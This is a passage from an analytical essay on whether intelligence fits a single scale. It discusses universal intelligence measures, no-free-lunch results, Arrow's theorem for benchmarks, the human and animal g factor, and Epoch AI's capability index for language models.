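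Nobody would propose one of these machines as a serious standard, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has a good account of what makes a machine natural. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how likely universal machines are to simulate one another, given the lengths of the translators, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require short translators to and from some accepted machine, but someone would have to choose that machine. The requirement might also exclude less than one would hope. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine with ε at 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the translator in the other direction can also be short if the favoured policy is simple.

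Universal intelligence therefore still depends on a choice of weights. It replaces thousands of small decisions about tasks with one decision about a machine. This is simpler, but Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only "a relative theory of intelligence". They leave open whether rankings would differ much between the machines people would actually consider. Perhaps a dog would score higher than a worm under every ordinary programming language, but no one has shown this, and it would be hard to check because the score is incomputable.

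Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other if every computable environment counts as a dimension, which is awkward for the multidimensional account. Suppose agent C does at least as well as agent A in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two must act differently after some shared history. Some environment reproduces that history, then rewards A's choice forever and gives C nothing. A does better in that environment, so C does not dominate A.

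C's clear lead over A in the table therefore depends on limiting the comparison to four tests. Even the partial ranking disappears when all conceivable environments are included. People who reject a single scale but still want to call one system better than another have to restrict the range to goals and environments of interest, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

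People sometimes argue that the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about learning and search, make general intelligence impossible. Majumdar gives the version for learning, in which every learning algorithm has the same expected error when that error is averaged uniformly over all possible targets.

For example, someone lays out three cards in a row, each red or black, and a learner guesses the third after seeing the first two. There are eight possible rows, and for any first two cards, the third is red in one row and black in another. Every guessing rule is therefore right in exactly four rows, so a learner that expects patterns to continue does no better than one that expects them to break.

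Majumdar correctly concludes that no notion of general learning is independent of the mix of tasks. But a uniform average is also a choice of weights, and a strange one, because most long sequences have no pattern. If all sequences were equally likely, past experience would not help any learner. Our world has patterns such as seasons, grammar and gravity, and a learner that expects patterns does much better in it than one that doesn't.

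This is roughly how *Universal Intelligence* answers the objection. The theorems assume uniform weights, and Legg and Hutter's weights are not uniform. The answer works, but it means accepting that the ranking of learners comes partly from the weights. The failures that offset a learner's successes can also all be on patternless sequences that nobody needs to predict, so a learner can succeed on some problems without failing on others that anyone will ever face.

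Another way to avoid choosing weights is to score each system by its lowest possible average under any weights. For a finite list of tasks, Majumdar proves that this equals the system's score on its worst task, which is 30 for the human in the table, 12 for C and 10 for A. This gives a full ranking without any weights, but the ranking depends heavily on which tasks are listed. If the list included calculating a hundred digits of pi in one's head, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention as something humans can't do, the human's score would drop to 0. Majumdar rejects worst-case scoring partly because a single unfavorable task can ruin any system's score.

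Majumdar's own definition of AGI in *The Relativity of AGI* sets nine conditions instead of producing a single score. They include breadth, transfer of learning from one task to another, and calibration (being right about as often as one's stated confidence implies). Several conditions have their own pass mark or tolerance, so whoever applies the definition has to choose those as well as the mix of tasks. Majumdar leaves room for agreement because he accepts claims about one exact mix and also claims about a restricted set of mixes, such as "The human beats A whenever physical tasks count for at least 42%."

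### Benchmarks as elections

A benchmark designer might hope to avoid the problem of units by throwing away the scores and keeping only the order in which each task ranks the systems. Combining those rankings is then like counting votes. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat AI models as candidates and tasks as voters, and apply a famous theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. No benchmark that combines only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

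- No single task dictates the final order.
- If every task ranks one model above another, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method works for any combination of rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

The usual method, counting how often each model beats the others, fails the third condition. In an example by Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks, and models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. A fourth model is then added, which loses to model 2 on all nine tasks and to model 1 on six. Models 1 and 2 keep the same order on every task, but model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16.

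In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in real results for older language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They ranked models by accuracy, speed and brevity of output. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models. When they added a version of Llama 2 less accurate than all the others, Claude fell to fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked. They could produce such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

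Comparing models in pairs by majority vote across criteria avoids this, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter output. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter output. Each model beats one of the others and loses to the other by two criteria to one, so none is best overall.

These results are weaker evidence about intelligence than they may look, because speed and brevity are hardly separate intellectual abilities. When Gordienko and colleagues used three measures of accuracy instead, majority voting gave a consistent order every time, but those measures were nearly identical. Gordienko and colleagues also show that Arrow's fourth condition is often unrealistic, because real rankings tend to have some structure. Majority voting gives a consistent order, for example, if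 the models can be arranged in a line, such as from small to large, so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Across all the combinations they tried, with one rule for breaking ties, majority voting gave a consistent order in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

Zhang and Hardt make clear that Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores. Adding C to the table leaves A's average at 58.75 and the human's at 62.5. But averaging requires ten points in maths to be worth the same as ten points in physical tasks, which brings back the problem of marking out of 50 or 100. Arrow's theorem therefore rules out one way of avoiding decisions about units and weights, not every possible single score.

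Zhang and Hardt also tested how fragile averages are. For seven benchmarks, they calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct answers on each task. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the share of random labels on each task that would change the final ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six quite different tasks, weights that differed by at most a factor of two could move one of 100 models by about 45 places. Weights within the same limit could reverse the order of 13% of all pairs of models.

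That is a large effect for one model, but even a deliberate search for changes that would disrupt the ranking left most pairs of models in their original order. Benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently were also more fragile, with a correlation of 0.96. Two artificial extremes in the comparison, one with random scores and one with the same task repeated a hundred times, probably raise that figure. The pattern is still to be expected, because weights can't matter much if all the tasks give the same ranking.

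### Two numbers in place of one

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) divide general intelligence into two measures, capability and generality. An agent with limited resources can't succeed at everything, so they understand generality as comprehensive performance up to a given level of difficulty. Generality depends on how an agent's successes are distributed between easy and hard tasks.

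Like Dhar and colleagues' second measure, this measure distinguishes an agent that fails only on hard tasks from one with the same average that also fails on easy ones. Both of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measures are "non-populational", meaning that they describe an individual agent without comparing it to a population of others. Human intelligence research, by contrast, derives its general factor from differences between people.

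Using two numbers still requires a common scale of difficulty. To plot successes against difficulty, one has to decide whether folding a shirt is harder than long division, and it is easier for most people but has been much harder for most machines. If human failure rates set the scale, an AI system that divides perfectly but can't fold a shirt fails at an easy task while succeeding at a harder one, so it looks less general. If machine failure rates set the scale, the same system may show no such gap. The metric separates two things that a single score mixes together, but it also depends on how we choose to compare different kinds of task.

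### Are all weightings equally reasonable?

If neither Model X nor Model Y dominates the other, some positive weights put X ahead and others put Y ahead. The same is true of any two systems compared on test scores. Even weights based on simplicity can be manipulated almost without limit by changing the reference machine.

This does not mean that every choice is equally good. Majumdar's proof that generality is relative puts all the weight on one task, and Leike and Hutter put nearly all of it on a trap designed for AIXI. Both weightings prove that a different result exists, but neither is a plausible measure of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel need a Model Y that is both different and plausible, and they assert without proof that there will always be one.

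*On the universal definition of intelligence* borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for comparing the plausibility of definitions: a definition should stay close to the existing concept, be exact, be fruitful for science and be simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres might be exact and simple, but it fails because it has little to do with what people mean by the word. A score that gives 99% of the weight to mental arithmetic fails for a similar reason.

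Such criteria can exclude bad weightings, but they are unlikely to leave only one. Carnap thought that questions of this kind have more and less satisfactory answers, but no strictly right one. In the worked example, if maths and coding have the same weight as each other, and so do the other two tests, A overtakes the human once maths and coding make up about 53% of the total. It is hard to see how we could use closeness to the ordinary concept, or fruitfulness, to choose between 50% and 56%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore seem to be right about A and the human.

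"Always" is too strong if they mean that reasonable models will disagree about the order of every pair, since no sensible model puts A above C. They also accept that chess programs are narrower than humans on almost any plausible metric, so they expect plausible models to agree on some comparisons. If abilities are strongly correlated across systems, most pairs will be like A and C, or close to it, and an arbitrary choice among reasonable weights will seldom change the order.

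## Do human and animal abilities fit on one scale?

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores are related. It is 1 if results on one test match results on the other perfectly, and 0 if results on one don't help predict results on the other. Strong correlations between abilities are the best defence of a single scale, because Model X and Model Y would then rank nearly everyone in the same order, even if they were based on very different tests.

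Suppose Model X adds up the scores on k tests, and Model Y adds up the scores on k completely different tests. All the tests have the same spread, and any two of them correlate at r. The two totals then correlate at:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from counting pairs of scores. There are k² ways to pair a score from one total with a score from the other, and each pair adds r to the covariance of the totals. Within each total, each of the k scores adds 1 to the variance, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different scores adds r. Dividing the covariance, k²r, by the variance, k + k(k − 1)r, gives the formula.

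| Correlation between tests (r) | Totals of 5 tests | Totals of 10 tests | Totals of 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

If scores follow a bell curve, two totals that correlate at 0.95 rank about 90% of pairs of people in the same order. At a correlation of 0.56, the share falls to 69%, compared with 50% by chance.

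Models that use the same tests with different weights agree even more. If the four tests in the earlier table of two AI systems and a human had equal spreads and correlated with each other at only 0.2 across a large population, the table's two sets of weights would still give totals that correlate at 0.96.

Even a total that hardly depends on the weights can be a poor predictor of any particular ability. If r is 0.2, a total of thousands of tests correlates with one further test at only about 0.45, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation on that test. The formula also assumes that Model X's tests correlate with Model Y's as strongly as with each other. This may be false if one model's tests are verbal puzzles and the other's involve catching balls.

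### The positive manifold in humans

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, reported such correlations in *General Intelligence* (1904). He tested how well schoolchildren could detect small differences with each of three senses, and had three people grade the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and a grading were positive. The smallest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38. Spearman estimated that the average would be about 0.54 without measurement error. However, he had repeat measurements only for the children's common sense, and assumed that his other measures were about as reliable.

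Tests of human cognition have correlated positively ever since, across populations and cultures, as Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Psychologists call this pattern the **positive manifold**. To summarise it in one dimension, researchers often extract the **first principal component**:

1. They rescale the scores so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1.
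2. They consider all weighted totals of the tests whose squared weights add up to 1. Without this limit, one could increase the spread just by using bigger weights.
3. They choose the weights that spread people out most widely. The resulting total is the first component, which serves as an estimate of *g*.
4. They divide its variance by the number of tests. This gives the share of all the variance in the test scores that the component carries.

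If K tests all correlate at r, the best weights are equal and the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Ten tests that correlate at 0.4 give a share of 46%. According to Krakauer, the share in human test batteries is typically 40 to 60%, which for ten tests means correlations of roughly 0.33 to 0.56. The share is this high because people's results on different tests correlate moderately well, not because the method guarantees it. But the share is never zero, since even with five unrelated tests the first component carries 20%.

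The first component's weights come from the data, but they also depend on which tests someone chose, so the component is not the non-arbitrary score that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say cannot exist. A battery with six vocabulary tests and one map-reading test will produce a component that mostly reflects vocabulary. The procedure also gives more weight to tests that correlate strongly with the others in the battery, regardless of their importance.

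The pattern also appears outside Western school systems. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) collected 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people. They found a single factor in 71 of the sets, and several factors that themselves reduced to one in 23 of the other 26. On average, the first factor explained 46% of the variance. The British Psychological Society notes in its account of the work that finding one factor in every dataset does not prove it is the same factor each time. Krakauer cites evidence that it often is, since *g* factors from independently designed test batteries have correlated above 0.95.

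Those correlations are between estimated factors, which exclude whatever is specific to each test. Plain totals agree less well. With ten tests each and r at 0.4, two totals correlate at 0.87 and rank roughly one pair of people in six in opposite orders. That is still a good result for a single scale. For people taking the kinds of tests psychologists normally use, the choice of weights matters much less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument suggests.

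They would reply that those tests leave out too much. They mention recognising objects in a cluttered scene, grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues, all of which require intelligence, and doubt that these abilities belong in one construct with verbal puzzles. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) confirm part of this in *The evolution of general intelligence*, noting that human test batteries typically don't test social cognition and that researchers understand little about how it relates to general ability.

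### Rival explanations of the same correlations

Correlations between human abilities are enough to justify a single scale for humans, whatever causes them. But the cause matters if we extend the scale to other kinds of minds, because they may lack whatever makes human abilities correlate.

Spearman's explanation was a single underlying ability, which he thought of as mental energy. Later supporters have suggested processing speed or brain efficiency. Burkart and colleagues list evidence that fits this view: *g* is partly heritable, correlates with brain size, and predicts school results, job performance and health better than specific abilities do.

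Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. In his theory, the mind has many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 processes and each test uses 40, chosen at random. Two tests will then share 16 processes on average, and their scores will correlate at about 16/40, or 0.4. The first component of ten such tests accounts for about 46% of the variance, much like that of a real battery of human tests.

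Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations between abilities by how they develop. Abilities start out independent but help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading gives the child more to remember. By adulthood the abilities correlate, although no single ability caused the others.

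Kovacs and Conway's 2016 process overlap theory resembles Thomson's but gives some processes a much larger role. Most tests require attention and working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time), along with skills specific to the test. Someone with weak attention will therefore do badly on many kinds of tests, even if they have excellent skills specific to those tests.

Correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right. A single ability that accounts for 40% of the variance on every test would also make all the tests correlate at 0.4, so a researcher with only the test scores could not tell it apart from Thomson's 100 processes. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proves a similar result for a statistical model of how variables are associated. Three versions of the model explain the associations differently but are mathematically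 equivalent. Spearman wrote that a correlation indicates something in common, and compared it to the wealth of two people rising and falling together because they own shares in the same stock. He left the nature of the common element for later research.

Developmental and training studies can also help explain why abilities correlate. Mutualism predicts that abilities correlate less in young children than in older ones. Other experiments train one process and check whether the others improve. Burkart and colleagues report that training working memory in mice raised *g*, mainly by improving selective attention. This fits process overlap theory well, but supporters of a single ability could reply that attention is a large part of that ability.

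As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress, *g*, whatever its cause, does not measure how general any one individual is. If everyone were an identical copy of one person, there would be no differences to analyse and so no *g*, but each copy could still do everything that person can do.

### Gardner and the three-level model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Howard Gardner to support their claim that general intelligence may not be a real, unified phenomenon. Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences originally listed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2024), published on Gardner's own site, Multiple Intelligences Oasis, places him in a line of critics that includes Louis Thurstone, who also proposed seven abilities, and J. P. Guilford, who proposed up to 150.

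People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on mathematical and spatial ones. This positive manifold is a problem for Gardner if his intelligences are supposed to be independent. His theory has a stronger case with musical and bodily skill, which ordinary intelligence tests leave out, but critics can call these talents rather than intelligences. Education Next's *Reframing the Mind* adds that Gardner attacks an outdated view. Thurstone was already arguing for several abilities in the 1930s, and from the 1950s many psychometricians (researchers who measure mental abilities) proposed hierarchies that combined a general factor with more specific ones.

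The most widely used hierarchy is the **Cattell–Horn–Carroll model**. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes its three levels. The top level is *g*. The middle level consists of broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), memory and processing speed. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities. John Carroll based his version on more than 460 data sets, and nearly all major IQ tests now follow the model.

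A psychologist can report both an overall score and a profile of broad abilities, which is a middle position between one scale and many. The profile adds a lot of information. If *g* accounts for 46% of the variance on a test, the scores of people with the same *g* will still be about 73% as spread out as those of the whole population. Two people with the same IQ can therefore find quite different things easy.

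Gardner's work gives Chilson and Schwitzgebel too little support to claim that human abilities have no common dimension. Their weaker claim, that people may lack an all-purpose mechanism, still stands because Thomson's theory and mutualism both explain the correlations without one. The disagreement over whether there are seven abilities or 150 also supports their claim that there is no obvious way to divide up the mind.

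### General factors within animal species

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that IQ-style puzzle solving correlates with a broader capacity "in one species" at best. Similar patterns exist in other species, but they are weaker and less consistent.

The best evidence comes from mice. A standard battery has five tasks: learning to fear a signal, learning to avoid something unpleasant, finding a way through a maze, telling smells apart, and navigating in a pool of water. Burkart and colleagues report that the first component usually accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance. In one experiment with 43 mice, it did not simply reflect fear, activity, or sensory and motor abilities. Mice with higher scores also did better on tests of reasoning, such as working out the meaning of a new item by elimination. But in a different battery, given to 60 mice, the first component accounted for only 19% of the variance,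 and no general factor emerged.

Results for primates are mixed. In 30 rhesus macaques given six tasks, the first component explained 48% of the variance. One team found no general factor in 106 chimpanzees given a battery of physical and social tasks, but another team found one in 99 chimpanzees using a slightly changed version of the battery. The first team also found no general factor in 105 two-year-old children, so its chimpanzee result may reflect the tests or the analysis more than the animals.

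*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that most bird species resemble mice and humans in having one general factor, but that song sparrows have two factors. A 2022 analysis found no general factor in cleaner fish. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) reanalysed the data and challenged that conclusion in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*

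It is better to compare animals and humans on the correlations between tests than on the share of variance explained by the first component, because that share is larger in short batteries, and animal batteries are short. The animal share of 30 to 40% is close to the human figure, but with five tests, an average correlation of only about 0.23 gives 38%. Five human tests that correlate at 0.4 would give 52%.

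Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, averaged 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and got 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. If five tests all correlated at 0.185, the first component would still explain 35% of the variance, so the low average is consistent with the shares that earlier researchers took as evidence for *g*. Total scores on two different sets of five such tests would correlate at only 0.53, so a biologist who used one set to find the cleverest mouse in a colony could easily get a different answer with the other.

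Noisy measurements may explain some of the gap between animals and humans, since fear or lack of hunger can make an animal fail a test. If repeat tests of the same animals correlated at only 0.5, Spearman's correction would double the average correlation to 0.37. Test results can also make ability look more general than it is. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, notes that several tasks may all depend on one narrower mechanism, such as learning by association, and would then correlate even if the birds had no general ability.

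### Ranking species against one another

A general factor within humans and another within mice do not put the two species on the same scale, because each factor measures how far an individual is from the average of its own species, and the tasks differ. To compare species, researchers have to give them the same tasks or count the same kinds of behaviour.

Burkart and colleagues describe several such comparisons, which are the best evidence for a ladder of animal intelligence. One analysis combined results for 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory problem, including tool use and reaching food by a detour. A single factor predicted 85% of the species rankings, and great apes ranked highest. Another analysis used published reports of how often 62 primate species innovate, learn from each other, use tools, extract hidden food and deceive one another. One factor explained 65% of the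 variance. If the five measures correlate equally, each pair correlates at about 0.56, and two totals that each combine five such measures would correlate at about 0.87. A rough ranking of primates therefore seems fairly robust.

Part of that strength comes from the choice of species. Burkart and colleagues point out that a sample ranging from great apes to lemurs will have a larger first component than one with the same number of closely related species. The large overall differences in the wider sample outweigh small specific ones. A single ranking is therefore least reliable for comparing similar species. A study of 23 great apes from four species found no general factor, and neither did a study of 99 animals from seven primate species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisy and that special tendencies can hide a general factor when species are otherwise similar.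 For example, chimpanzees and orangutans are keener than gorillas and bonobos on extracting hidden food.

Even a perfect ranking of species would not prove that they have a general ability in different amounts. Suppose one species has a specialised mechanism for finding food, a second has that and one for using tools, and a third has both and one for deception. The third would do at least as well as the others on every task, although none of the mechanisms is general. Burkart and colleagues consider this possibility and think it is hard to reconcile with the correlation between the species factor and brain size. That correlation seems a weak reason to doubt it, since extra mechanisms might also need extra brain tissue.

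Several of their critics object to inferring a mental trait from a statistical pattern. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a cognitive trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and question ranking species by cognitive ability. These objections are convincing against inferring a single cause, but weaker against a rough ranking, which could be useful to a biologist even if it had no single cause.

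The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for the ladder. Innovation, tool use and deception are things humans do well, so we should expect our closest relatives to rank near the top. Some birds that store food have excellent memories for where and when they hid it, but this ability typically doesn't carry over to other problems. A list with ten kinds of food-storing task would move these birds up and most monkeys down. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, reports that Juliane Bräuer, Natalie Uomini and their co-authors call for studying each species in its own right, including abilities in which animals outdo humans, instead of using human intelligence as the benchmark.

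Fair testing is difficult too. A fish may fail a task because it can't see the signal well or doesn't want the reward. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, conclude that nonhuman vertebrates all have the same kinds of cognitive ability, and that apparent differences in kind come from tests that don't allow for such problems. They think species differ in degree, but the main difference they see is in how much researchers must adjust the conditions before an animal succeeds. The amount of adjustment could in principle serve as a scale, but it would partly measure how well a species suits human laboratories.

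In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further, arguing that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, language and other agents, and that the intelligence of different agents is therefore incommensurable (it has no common measure). This claim is too strong as a general rule. In the comparison that included two-year-old children, the children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than orangutans. The children did better than both ape species on the social tasks. The children therefore dominated both species on these two averages, though the size of their lead over the chimpanzees depends on how much the social tasks count.

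## Do the test scores of AI systems fit on one scale?

Language models can take hundreds of tests, so researchers have far more data on them than on mice or macaques. Scores on different tests correlate even more strongly across these models than across people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this correlation in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one number for each model. The index is a serious attempt to put AI systems on a single scale, and its errors show what such a scale leaves out.

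### How the index works

The method comes from item response theory, a family of models that testers in education developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point.

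For example, the ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 150, so on ARC-AGI α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, and the predicted score is about 72%. On WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.368 and the predicted score is 59%. Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130, and its predicted scores are 4% on ARC-AGI and 23% on WeirdML.

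Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the observed scores. This works because different models take some of the same tests. Suppose one model takes an easy test and a medium one, and another takes the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test let us compare the two models, and therefore also the easy and hard tests, even though neither model took all three. The calculation uses no information about who made a model, when it came out or how much computing power went into it.

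Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This does not settle whether a 10-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

Real scores don't fit the formula exactly. All its slopes are positive, so a model with a higher capability should do better on every benchmark. If that were always true, no model could be better than another at coding but worse at interpreting images.

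Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They write that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and that they used one for simplicity. The formula still fit well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, although this figure was helped by using the same scores to make the estimates. Some of the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

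The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight, as with the coding test in the earlier table. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much the selection can matter for one model. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes but recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks from one field, such as maths. A model can then score 160 in maths and 155 overall. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks to build a version for that field.

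### How much does one dimension explain?

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) is an early study of the correlations behind such an index. The study filtered 3,862 language models from a public repository down to 591, because many were near-copies that would have distorted the results. The models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with the roughly 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give for human tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the models' scores.

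Those models are now very old by the field's standards, but later studies have found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 models on more than 100,000 questions from 163 tasks, and one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance.

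Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used data from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and some of those were the same model set to reason for different amounts before answering. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Zhu compared each component with the largest one likely to appear in random data of the same size, and only the first was larger.

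Every pair of benchmarks in Zhu's data correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula for totals of human test scores then implies that two totals of six benchmarks each, with none shared, would correlate at about 0.96. The two totals would rank roughly nine in ten pairs of AI systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y would therefore rank most of these systems similarly, even if they had no benchmark in common.

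But Zhu's 12 benchmarks don't test vision. The leaderboard had one benchmark that combined text and images, but Zhu left it out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider mix, including video and computer use, and its first component explains only about half the variance. That component's weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmark scores.

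Models score high on the second component in Epoch AI's analysis if they are good at operating a computer or completing long jobs, and bad at video, visual physics and very hard maths. The five highest scorers were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, so Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness". It was only just distinguishable from noise. Many models had not taken all the tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the most similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are. The pattern is still believable because it matches the errors Ho and colleagues found and Anthropic's known focus on coding. However, Ho and colleagues used much the same data as Epoch AI, so the two analyses are not independent evidence.

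### Evidence for more dimensions

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI has been weakening as developers specialise. He grouped models by release date and calculated the first component's share for each group, using four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding. The share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that. The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to test whether a second factor exists.

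A somewhat better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of the first two periods. The share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences in design, such as training some models specifically for coding. But seven models per period is still very few, and the tests were also becoming less informative. As leading models approach full marks on a benchmark, the small remaining differences are increasingly noise, which lowers correlations.

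Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain in one area at the expense of another. But removing the component produces most of that average by itself. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so without it each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone makes the correlations average about −1/4.

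The pattern among the remaining scores is more informative than their average. Models that did unusually well on competition maths also tended to do unusually well on graduate-level science questions, and the same was true of school arithmetic and coding. Those particular pairings are not mathematically inevitable, although with 19 models they could easily change.

Zhu looked for further dimensions by hiding one benchmark and predicting its scores from the other eleven, summarised either as a single average or as three factors. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, the average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors for 81%. A dimension can therefore help with prediction even if it is too small to stand out from random data.

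That gain appeared with linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With tree-based methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups, three factors predicted worse than the single average. The linear result is probably more reliable, because the linear methods made smaller errors overall and tree-based methods often need more than 96 cases to work well. Even if the linear result is right, the improvement is only four percentage points.

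Krumdick and colleagues have better evidence because they work with individual questions instead of average scores. They estimated a new model's abilities from a few questions and then predicted its scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted. After 16 carefully chosen questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. A version of their method with several abilities did better than a version with one, though it still has one general ability that affects every question, and the other abilities add to it or subtract from it. This structure is similar to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities.

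Nobody has established how many broad abilities there are. Zhu notes that one earlier analysis found three factors and another found eight, and that the number depends on the rule for choosing which factors to keep as well as on the data.

### Why scores rise together

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a sample that runs from old to new will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Krakauer found that release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of five benchmarks. If the benchmarks had nothing else in common, release date alone would make any two of them correlate at between 0.47 and 0.72.

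The actual correlations averaged 0.82. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, they still averaged 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, which lowered the first factor's share from about 75% to 60% of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. The size of that drop is very uncertain and could be anything from zero to about 33 percentage points. Still, both analyses suggest that a model that scores well for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others.

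The range of model release dates also makes it hard to compare correlations. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But some benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and others only for models released since the end of 2024. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering the longer period will tend to show higher correlations, because a 2019 model scores below a 2025 one on almost any test.

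Model size is another common cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor on one large leaderboard is mostly a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from capabilities, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that does not.

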